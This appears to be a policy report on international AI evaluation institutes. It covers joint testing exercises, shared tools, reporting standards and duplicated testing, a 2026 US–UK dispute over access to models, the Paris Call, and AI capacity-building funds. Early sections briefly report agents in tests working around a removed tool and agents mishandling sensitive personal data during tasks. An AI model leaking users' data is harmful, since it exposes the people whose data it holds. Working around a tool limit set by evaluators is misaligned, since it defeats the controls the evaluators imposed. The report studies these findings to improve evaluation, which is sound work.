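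The institutes changed several things for the third exercise. They used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts out of the human checkers' main worksheets to avoid influencing the checkers. They also recorded whether each answer made sense and whether the agent had invented anything, which helps distinguish an agent that refuses to commit fraud from one that tries and fails.

Agents were harder to judge than chatbots. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The humans also disagreed with each other on some tasks, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. With only 156 tasks in each language, a pass rate of 46%, roughly the better agent's average, has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

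For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from the same settings, and each then varied different ones. This is a sensible way to divide the work because the common starting point lets the teams compare results, and the variations show which settings matter.

Most changes to the test setup mattered less than expected. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, partly because the agents found simple ways around the missing tool. Doubling the limit on tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The choice of test made the biggest difference, as both models did far worse on Cybench than on the easier Intercode.

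This doesn't necessarily contradict the first exercise, where small differences changed the scores a lot. The largest correction there came from fixing how the software read the answers and when it cut them off, and a model can't work around a program that misreads its reply. The third exercise also had little statistical power, and its hacking tests covered only two models, so it could have missed smaller effects.

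The agents' transcripts revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. There were signs of similar technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the problems don't explain all of those failures, but they probably made both models look somewhat weaker than they were.

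### Did the institutes agree on a common tool?

Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation framework, featured in all three exercises. In the first, the institutes tried Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's framework, to see how well the two could work together. In the second, Britain ran the hacking tests in Inspect. In the third, Britain proposed code to convert the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard form, while Singapore ran the fraud and data-leak tests in Moonshot.

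Each institute therefore tended to use its own framework for the part it led. The Network's written guidance came later, in 2026, and lists both frameworks as examples without recommending one over the other. This order suggests that teams began to work alike mainly because a good free tool was available, and that formal agreement followed. However, the institutes also agreed on methods within each exercise, and nobody seems to have published a survey of why evaluators choose Inspect, so this is an inference.

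If this is right, it helps explain why evaluators have shared tools more easily than aid donors have shared procedures. An evaluator that adopts Inspect saves months of programming and can still write any test it likes, whereas donors had little to gain for themselves by harmonizing procedures.

A shared tool does little to guarantee comparable results, because its users still choose their own settings. The field also depends on whoever maintains the tool, much as users of the Demographic and Health Surveys depended on the American government. The risk is smaller with free software than with a survey, because other people can keep using and repairing the code if the British government stops funding it.

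Evaluators have also lacked a common format for results. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 different formats and designed a single one to replace them, with feedback from about 150 researchers. Converters automatically translate results from three popular frameworks, Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. By May 2026, the collection of results in this format covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests with published scoring rules).

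The project doesn't require evaluators to change how they test, which should make it easier to join. It accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones, so it can list both of LLaMA's MMLU scores with the source of each. But a converter can't supply information that the original team never wrote down. Batzner and colleagues describe this kind of infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone.

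### What a comparable report has to contain

The main official attempt to settle this is NIST's draft guidance, known as NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Following it is voluntary. The Network's guidance, which appeared in July 2026, builds on the draft. Under that guidance, another team should be able to find out:

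- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts, the tools and settings such as temperature;
- the number of tasks and attempts, and the rule for combining attempts into a score;
- how answers were graded, and how well an AI judge agreed with humans on a sample;
- the margin of error;
- the version of the code, with full logs of what the model read and wrote.

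The guidance advises teams always to grade answers in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts to each model if they want to know the best it can do. In that case, they should improve the prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise, a model may score well simply because the team adjusted its prompt to those questions.

The margin of error matters because a gap between two scores may be due to chance. NIST has published a statistical method for estimating the margin, using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and reports that the method is often more precise than current techniques.

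Most published results fall far short of this list. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 results for only the few settings that another team would need to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the results, and the temperature was missing from 93.9%. None of the results from tests of agents included the plan the agent followed or the limits on its work.

Companies that tested their own models reported even less about their test settings than independent evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues compared reports from both groups for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, the independent evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. Developers could report these settings with almost no extra work, since their engineers must have chosen them to run the tests.

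UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a Canadian proposal that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons. Publishing those questions could help someone misuse them or let the answers enter a future model's training data. Evaluators can therefore fully compare their results on the most dangerous abilities only if they trust each other enough to exchange material privately.

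### How much do evaluators overlap?

Reuel and colleagues counted 49,865 pairings of a model and a benchmark in public sources. Of these, 98.2% had results from only one party. About 900 had results from more than one, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of those.

The results look much worse in a narrower comparison, limited to the 181 cases in which different organizations reported the same measurement for the same model. Their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these cases, or 52%. This comparison is a better guide to what happens when separate organizations test the same thing, but the sample is small and probably unusual, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which may explain some of the differences on short tests.

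These counts can miss duplicated work. They cover only public results, while institutes and companies keep many of their tests of unreleased models private. They also treat two benchmarks as different even if both measure the same skill, such as finding flaws in software, so two teams building nearly the same test would not appear as an overlap. With 2,273 benchmarks in one collection, some such duplication has surely happened, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

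Many existing tests also no longer separate the best models from one another, a problem known as saturation. AI Evaluation Digest's newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a systematic review of 60 benchmarks that found half of them saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private did not clearly protect against saturation.

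That last result bears on a programme NIST launched in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, starting with models that interpret images. Hidden data should stop models from memorizing the answers, and having one organization score every model removes many of the differences described above. But if the review is right, hidden tests will still become too easy as models improve, so someone has to keep paying for new ones.

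### When is a second test worth paying for?

Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If a second team instead reruns the first test, it will tend to miss the same abilities, and the chance that both miss one stays near 20%.

Most real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose both tests miss the danger 10% of the time because of a shared blind spot, such as a tool that neither team gives the agent. Separate mistakes raise each test's total miss rate to 20%.

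| Misses due to a shared blind spot | Each test misses | Both tests miss | Reduction from the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | None |

Whether the reduction justifies the cost depends on how much damage a miss would do. If a model has a 5% chance of having the dangerous ability and a second test costs $500,000, an independent test would prevent a miss in 0.8% of cases (5% of 16%). It would pay for itself if a miss did more than about $63 million of damage. With the 10% blind spot, the damage would have to exceed about $113 million. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a second test makes sense for the ability to help with a biological attack and much less sense for primary-school arithmetic.

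Two tests also produce more false alarms than one, much as two funders let more harmful projects through. Someone then has to find out which test is wrong, and can do so only if both teams kept good records.

Different kinds of error call for different kinds of repetition:

| What may be wrong | What can reveal it | Example from the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | More attempts by the same team | About half of Intercode tasks solved on only some attempts |
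| A team's code | A second team running the same suite | Singapore's first score on GSM8K |
| The test itself | A different suite, or a careful reading of transcripts | The wrong file name in Intercode |
| The judge | Human checkers | Warnings followed by harmful advice |
| Local conditions | Tests adapted to the language and country | The expired copyright on *The Waste Land* |

A single organization can reduce random variation in its results by running a test a few times. In the hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten instead of five added little. More runs don't fix a flaw in the test itself, however. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, were faulty, so many evaluators could have run it correctly and still reported misleading scores.

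The best reason for governments in different countries to test for the same danger is to adapt the tests to local conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the same answer from a model can be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another, depending on factors such as local infrastructure and laws. An institute in Nairobi that tests for fraud in Kiswahili isn't wasting money, even if one in London has already tested for fraud in English.

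Most of the repetition that governments have made public looks useful by these standards. The institutes knew that the mathematics test in the first exercise was already too easy for leading models, but by running it three times they found an error and learned to agree on methods in advance. They would learn much less from running it again now. When the American and British institutes tested one of Anthropic's Claude models before its release in 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Their errors were probably more independent than they would have been with a shared suite, but their results are harder to compare.

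South Korea and Singapore offer a good model for follow-up work. The third exercise had suggested that agents sometimes mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them, so the two institutes ran a further evaluation to investigate this (Singapore AISI, 2026). *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes tests of agents on everyday jobs with several steps, such as customer service. Examining an important but tentative result more closely, as they did, is usually a better use of money than repeating the whole exercise.

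The clearest waste comes from poor records. Batzner and colleagues report that researchers who want to study many results together may spend weeks cleaning up data or have to rerun whole sets of tests at great expense. These reruns only recover information that the first team had but didn't publish, so they don't serve as a check on anyone's work. Having fewer evaluators would not prevent this, but funders could prevent much of it by requiring grantees to publish full logs and settings.

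## How far have government AI safety institutes coordinated?

Government AI safety institutes have agreed on a fair amount about how to test AI models but on almost nothing about who should test what. There seems to be no public case of an institute giving up a task because another already does it. Doing so would also be risky, because the other institute could lose access to the models. In September 2026, the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them, and the institute had no legal power to require access. Any country that had relied on the British tests would have lost them too.

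### From "safety" to "measurement"

The Network began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India don't belong to it.

Earlier that year, governments had agreed at a summit in Seoul that their institutes would promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Centre for Future Generations observes that each country could largely decide for itself what that meant. Governments and companies at the summit also promised to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose a severe risk, and to confirm them in February 2025. Every institute could then have tested models against the same thresholds.

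In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the Network, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". Its stated aim is to build internationally recognized ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The British government announced the new name and the UK's new role as coordinator in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The announcement does not give the coordinator any say over other members' budgets or test plans.

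The two largest national participants describe the Network's purpose differently. The British minister responsible for AI said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The American agency NIST states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. A narrow focus on measurement probably helps keep both governments in the group, since they can agree on how to calculate a margin of error without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI companies.

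### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026, the members published eight points on which they agreed. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its everyday performance;
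- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately in their reports;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them;
- estimate how uncertain the results are and whether they would hold in real use;
- consider other languages and cultures.

The eight points are good advice, and the joint testing exercises had shown why several of them matter. But an institute could accept all eight without adding or dropping a single test. The one Paris target that aid donors met had the same weakness. NIST calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts. Agreement was probably easier because CAISI, a large member, was already doing much of what the group agreed to.

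The members also listed five questions they had not settled. By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of them.

| Open question in February 2026 | Institute that wrote about it |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada |
| What should they put first when money, people and time are short? | France |
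| Should they start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | None so far |
| How flexible should templates for reports be? | None so far |

The first question matters because companies rarely use a model by itself. For instance, a bank's chatbot combines a model with instructions, customer records and filters, and it may leak personal data even if the model did well in laboratory tests. Singapore's institute recommends building realistic test environments and judging both a system's result and how the system reached it.

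According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first ask who will use the result and which findings would change what that person does next. They should then run quick, cheap tests and investigate further only where these turn something up.

The French advice would help any single institute avoid wasted work, but institutes that each followed it independently could still duplicate one another's work. Ten institutes might each conclude that hacking is the most urgent danger and all test for it. To avoid this, they would have to share their priorities, and some would have to choose second-best topics.

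### Guidance that binds nobody

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance in July 2026. It covers only automated evaluations that use existing tests, with software or another AI model grading the answers. The Network chose this subject because new evaluators will probably start with such tests.

The guidance doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people carry out a dangerous task, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It excludes tests of agents too, although the members say much of the advice applies to such tests and plan to give agents particular attention in later work.

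These omissions are reasonable in a first document, but they include much of what governments most want to know. An institute has to test a model as an agent to find out whether it can break into a computer network. And because the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

The guidance does not require members to do anything. It describes what third-party evaluators (organizations that test other people's models) "should" do. In the main text on planning and running tests, no institute promises to follow the advice itself or to accept results from others who do.

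One of its footnotes refers to a stronger rule, the EU code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI law. The code requires their evaluations to be sound and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test. So where evaluators do face a requirement, it comes from one member's rules and applies to companies that want to operate in that member's market.

### Has any institute dropped a task?

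No institute appears to have published a decision to stop testing for a risk because another institute already tests for it. A clear sign of a real division of work would be if Japan's institute, for example, announced that it would stop testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons and rely on the British institute's results.

Government AI safety institutes have divided work among themselves only in small or temporary ways. In some joint exercises, one institute ran all the tests of a certain kind, but only for that exercise. For the July 2026 papers, the institutes split up the writing, with one institute per question.

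Shared software may be a better example of coordination. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British evaluation framework. But using another institute's free software is much less risky than relying on its tests.

The public record could understate how far the institutes have coordinated, because they keep much of their work private. Two close allies, for example, may have agreed on who tests what. That would help those two, but the other members couldn't plan around an agreement they didn't know about.

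### How the British institute lost access to new models

The dispute of autumn 2026 grew out of US controls on who could use the newest models. In June, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that people could get around the safeguards. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

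On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to approved American organizations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without letting the British institute test it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. At about the same time, the British institute was able to test Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

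METR, an American nonprofit, had ten working days to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). It studied how well the model could do AI research, so its work was no substitute for British tests of hacking or biology.

On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched three more models between them. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

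An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, either US agencies had finished with Astra before the British tested it, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

The security argument has some force, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a chance to repair their own systems before anyone attacks them. But the argument is weaker for the models in this case, which the companies had already launched by the time the request became public (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British testers who had to wait could no longer find a problem in time for the company to fix it before launch.

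On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the reversal followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, and that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the companies nor the US president's representatives immediately answered questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal came 17 days after Politico's report and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

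Accounts differ on whether the White House had ordered the companies to withhold models or asked them to. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had good reason to treat a request as an order because its foreign customers had lost access to its best models only three months earlier.

### Why goodwill was not enough

The British institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies, and that changing this would require legislation. The events of September suggest that goodwill isn't enough. Anthropic had submitted its earlier models and may well have been happy to submit Mythos 5.1, but the US government seems to have been the obstacle.

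A British law could require companies to submit new models before selling them in Britain. Companies that want British customers would then have a reason to press the US government for permission to submit their models. But Parliament can't oblige the US government to grant it, so a serious disagreement would probably delay the model's release in Britain or prevent it, which some people would consider a success if the model were dangerous.

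Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on testing models before release. They suggest that it could help British testing firms grow, with the national accreditation body certifying the good ones, and lead research on neglected topics such as tracing what AI agents have done. They also think Britain is well placed to act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

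Following this advice would be a kind of specialization, but it has a drawback. The institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to the same article, and a research programme would not find those in time.

### Canada, Britain and the Five Eyes

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two will regularly exchange information about new AI abilities, risks and test methods. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

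The agreement is cautious about dividing the work, with the two governments only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" concerns security practices, such as how a company protects its systems. Neither government promises to accept the other's test results.

It could still make sense for countries to recognize each other's practices before their test results. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement promised to accept each other's security tests and later found that the results weren't comparable enough. Two countries that already trust each other with intelligence can check each other's methods in detail, and could start accepting each other's test results once they have evidence that the results match.

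Agreements between two countries have also led to joint tests. The American and British institutes tested a Claude model in 2024, and South Korea and Singapore later tested for the risk of data leaks. The American–British partnership was among the closest, but it didn't prevent the dispute two years later.

The use of Five Eyes channels leaves out six of the Network's ten members, because only four belong to the partnership. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU may never learn about the most serious findings, and would be unwise to give up their own tests on the assumption that they will.

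### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promised a public repository for material such as test tools and results. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

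A standard format and a shared repository would fix much of what makes results hard to compare. But the signers set no date for either and named no one to build or pay for them. As for the Network, they only recognize the role it "can play" in making results more comparable.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and remains open to others. The Dutch government's version from the following day lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. By the Dutch count, four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) have signed.

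The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Governments and companies had promised to agree on such limits by February 2025, 21 months earlier.

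The French presidency's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists "verification" among its urgent priorities, but the word doesn't appear in the Canadian version. Neither version specifies who would check whether signers keep their promises.

The Paris Call also probably would not have prevented the September dispute. In it, developers agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, could honour that commitment while making the British wait for US agencies to finish.

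### What holds the institutes back

Aid donors resisted harmonization because they would have lost control and public credit. Institutes have those reasons too, along with some stronger ones.

Secrecy limits coordination, because an institute can safely skip a test only if it knows that another institute has done it well. The US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If other countries don't know what the US tests for, they can't tell which of their own tests are unnecessary.

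Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Protectionism is hard to separate from security in this case, because a model that helps a bank find flaws in its software has both commercial and security value. American officials gave security as their motive, but a British bank that had to wait for access would have been at a disadvantage whatever the motive.

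Safety institutes with different mandates have still agreed on methods, but they find it harder to use one another's conclusions because each is answering a different question. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, so it may need evidence that can withstand a legal challenge. CAISI is meant to develop voluntary guidelines and help industry write standards. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations noted that Singapore's institute and the AI Office also had to balance safety against promoting innovation.

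The institutes have unequal staff and budgets. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is a small fraction of the British institute's budget. An institute this small has the most to gain from sharing the work, though it can offer the least in return. It can still contribute expertise that money alone doesn't buy, such as knowledge of local languages and laws.

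Secrecy and rivalry look like more serious obstacles than a lack of staff or money. A lack of staff should encourage institutes to share work, and the institute that lost access in September had the most money.

### Should the institutes divide the work?

The main argument for dividing test development among the institutes is that each test could be more thorough. Few people know both how AI models work and how someone might misuse a virus, and institutes compete for them with companies that pay more. If these experts are spread across ten small teams, each team may produce only a superficial test, when together they could produce a good one.

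Coordination would also benefit companies. If ten institutes each tested a model for ten working days, one after another, they would delay its release by 20 weeks. In practice they would have to test at the same time, and the company's engineers would have to answer ten sets of questions.

The argument against relying on another country is that a government may need an answer when the other country can't or won't provide one. Separate teams can also catch each other's mistakes, as long as they don't overlook the same things.

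Suppose three equal institutes want to test for three dangers. If each specializes in one, its deep test finds a real danger 90% of the time. If each covers all three, its shallower tests find a real danger 60% of the time. The second column of results also includes an independent 10% chance for each institute that it doesn't get the model in time.

| Tests for one danger | Found, if all have access | Found, if each may lack access |
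|---|---|---|
| One deep test | 90% | 81% |
| Three shallow tests with independent errors | 94% | 90% |
| Three shallow tests with the same blind spots | 60% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, three shallow tests are better than one deep test only if their errors are largely independent. As institutes adopt the same software and guidance, their tests will probably miss more of the same problems, which strengthens the case for specializing.

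The assumption about access favors separate testing too much. A request from the White House could cut off every foreign institute at once. If there were a 10% chance of a single decision blocking all three institutes, three independent tests would find the danger 84% of the time, and their advantage over one deep test would shrink from nine percentage points to three. Britain's excellent testing ability was of little use in September because it did not have the models.

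As a compromise, one or two institutes could lead on each serious danger while the others keep a small team that can rerun a sample of the tests and judge the results for their own country. Chemical regulators work similarly, accepting foreign data but deciding for themselves whether a product is safe enough. This arrangement would cost smaller members far less than testing for everything.

For the most serious dangers, it would be wise to have two lead institutes in different countries. One should be American as long as most of the leading companies are, because the US government is unlikely to cut off its own testers. That would mean relying heavily on CAISI, which has about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

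## Does AI capacity building in poorer countries repeat the problems of aid?

Governments, development banks and companies are setting up separate AI programmes for poorer countries, much as aid donors set up separate projects. There is good reason to expect overloaded officials, lost staff and duplicate courses, but hardly any evidence of them so far. The poorest countries may suffer more from promised money that never arrives than from having too many funders. Very little of the money seems to be for testing whether AI systems are safe, which many of these countries can't yet do for themselves.

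### Five levels of AI capacity

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on how to pay for AI capacity building. In it, the UN (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by their computing power, data, skilled workers, national strategies and digital economies.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Weak infrastructure, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
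| 1, "AI experimenters" | Pilot projects and some computing power in universities or government | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres and a few start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and companies |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in government and business | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models | Mostly private investors |

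In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. According to the UN, a country needs a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models to leave tier 0, along with a strategy and some cooperation with other countries.

Tier 0 countries have, by definition, very few AI experts in government, and a ministry with three people who understand AI can't easily deal with ten sponsors. The aid research found fragmentation most harmful where recipients had low administrative capacity, so separate sponsors could do the most damage in these countries.

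### Big promises and uncertain money

By mid-2025, sponsors had announced many AI programmes, but the UN considered much of the money uncertain. A summit on AI in Africa, for example, had resolved to create a $60 billion fund. Several sponsors had not clearly said where their money would come from.

The announcements also favoured some regions. The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries, which are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. Even if the African fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. Sponsors could therefore be crowding into some countries while neglecting others, as aid donors have done.

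The UN warns that separate funds may duplicate each other's administration and expertise, compete with each other, and pay for things that countries don't need. It also worries that funders lack a shared view of which measures work, and that pilot projects will multiply without anyone expanding the good ones. These are all familiar complaints about aid. But the UN presents them as risks and gives no example of a country where AI funds have interfered with each other.

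### A fund, a forum and a matching service

The UN proposed three remedies. The first is a pooled Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1–3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would run it, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund could close once it had met its goals, which would address the complaint that aid agencies never close.

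The number of countries sharing the fund matters more than its size. Dividing $3 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable countries would give each about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. The annual amount is less than a tenth of the British AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26, and it would have to cover computers, data and training. If 30 countries received $100 million each instead, the other 62 would have to wait.

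The UN also suggested some unusual ways to raise the money, such as having technology companies donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The UN based the idea on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. Unlike the ticket charge, which passengers had to pay, the donations would be voluntary, so a company could stop giving after a bad quarter.

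Another option is to borrow. Gavi, the vaccine fund, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using bonds that donor governments repay over 10–20 years. Those governments' pledges are legally binding, so this would protect recipients from a change of government in a donor country. The UN thinks such bonds would suit data centres, but the chips may be obsolete long before donors finish paying for them, whereas a vaccinated child stays protected for much longer.

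The second remedy is a forum where funders would share their plans every quarter, divide projects among themselves and agree on measures of success. It would have no money of its own, and every funder would keep making its own decisions. Aid donors made similar promises in Paris and missed nearly all their targets. The forum might still prevent some accidental duplication, such as two foundations digitizing the same archive because neither knew of the other's plans.

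The third is a service that matches gifts, such as computing time or expert advice, with countries that ask for them. This could help because sponsors otherwise tend to give what they happen to have.

### The Global Fund is still a proposal

In February 2026, Guterres told an AI summit in Delhi that the target for the proposed fund was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In its July *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, was still calling for the "establishment of the proposed" fund. The UN's *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the underlying commitment, lists only one milestone, the submission of the 2025 report.

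The most recent opportunity was an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that UN officials had expected calls to action and pledges, but no negotiated agreement. The summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

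The UN's own news report, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), carried by allAfrica, still describes the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". There is no sign that anyone has publicly pledged money or that the General Assembly has decided to create it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the fund.

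American support looks unlikely. At a Security Council meeting in September, the White House science adviser warned against letting international dialogue on AI "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund for computers and training isn't strictly governance, but the same officials would probably decide whether to pay for it.

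### A network of training centres

The UN's report also invited countries to create centres for AI capacity building and link them in a UN-supported network. The network has progressed faster than the fund. Institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean formed the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

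The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces the network to cooperation between Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority, and a Riyadh research centre that works under UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* explains that Kenya and Saudi Arabia had promoted the idea at the UN, where supporters hoped it would help universities, companies and governments donate services.

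A network is easier to start than a fund because each country can keep control of its own centre and nobody has to contribute billions of dollars. It is also easier to duplicate. The United Nations University has a Global AI Network of universities, companies and governments. China set up a Group of Friends on AI capacity building at the UN. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting, which more than 80 other countries attended (China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*). All three exist to promote cooperation on AI, though their members and activities may differ enough to justify keeping them separate.

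### Funds, banks, allies and companies

Africa has several large plans besides the $60 billion fund. The African Development Bank and UNDP, the UN's development agency, launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026 to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). In October, a UNDP team visited the bank to move the plan "from launch to delivery", starting with five countries (UNDP, 2026; Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026).

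A month later, the bank's former president proposed another $10 billion fund, which would anchor a wider $50 billion plan (Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026)).

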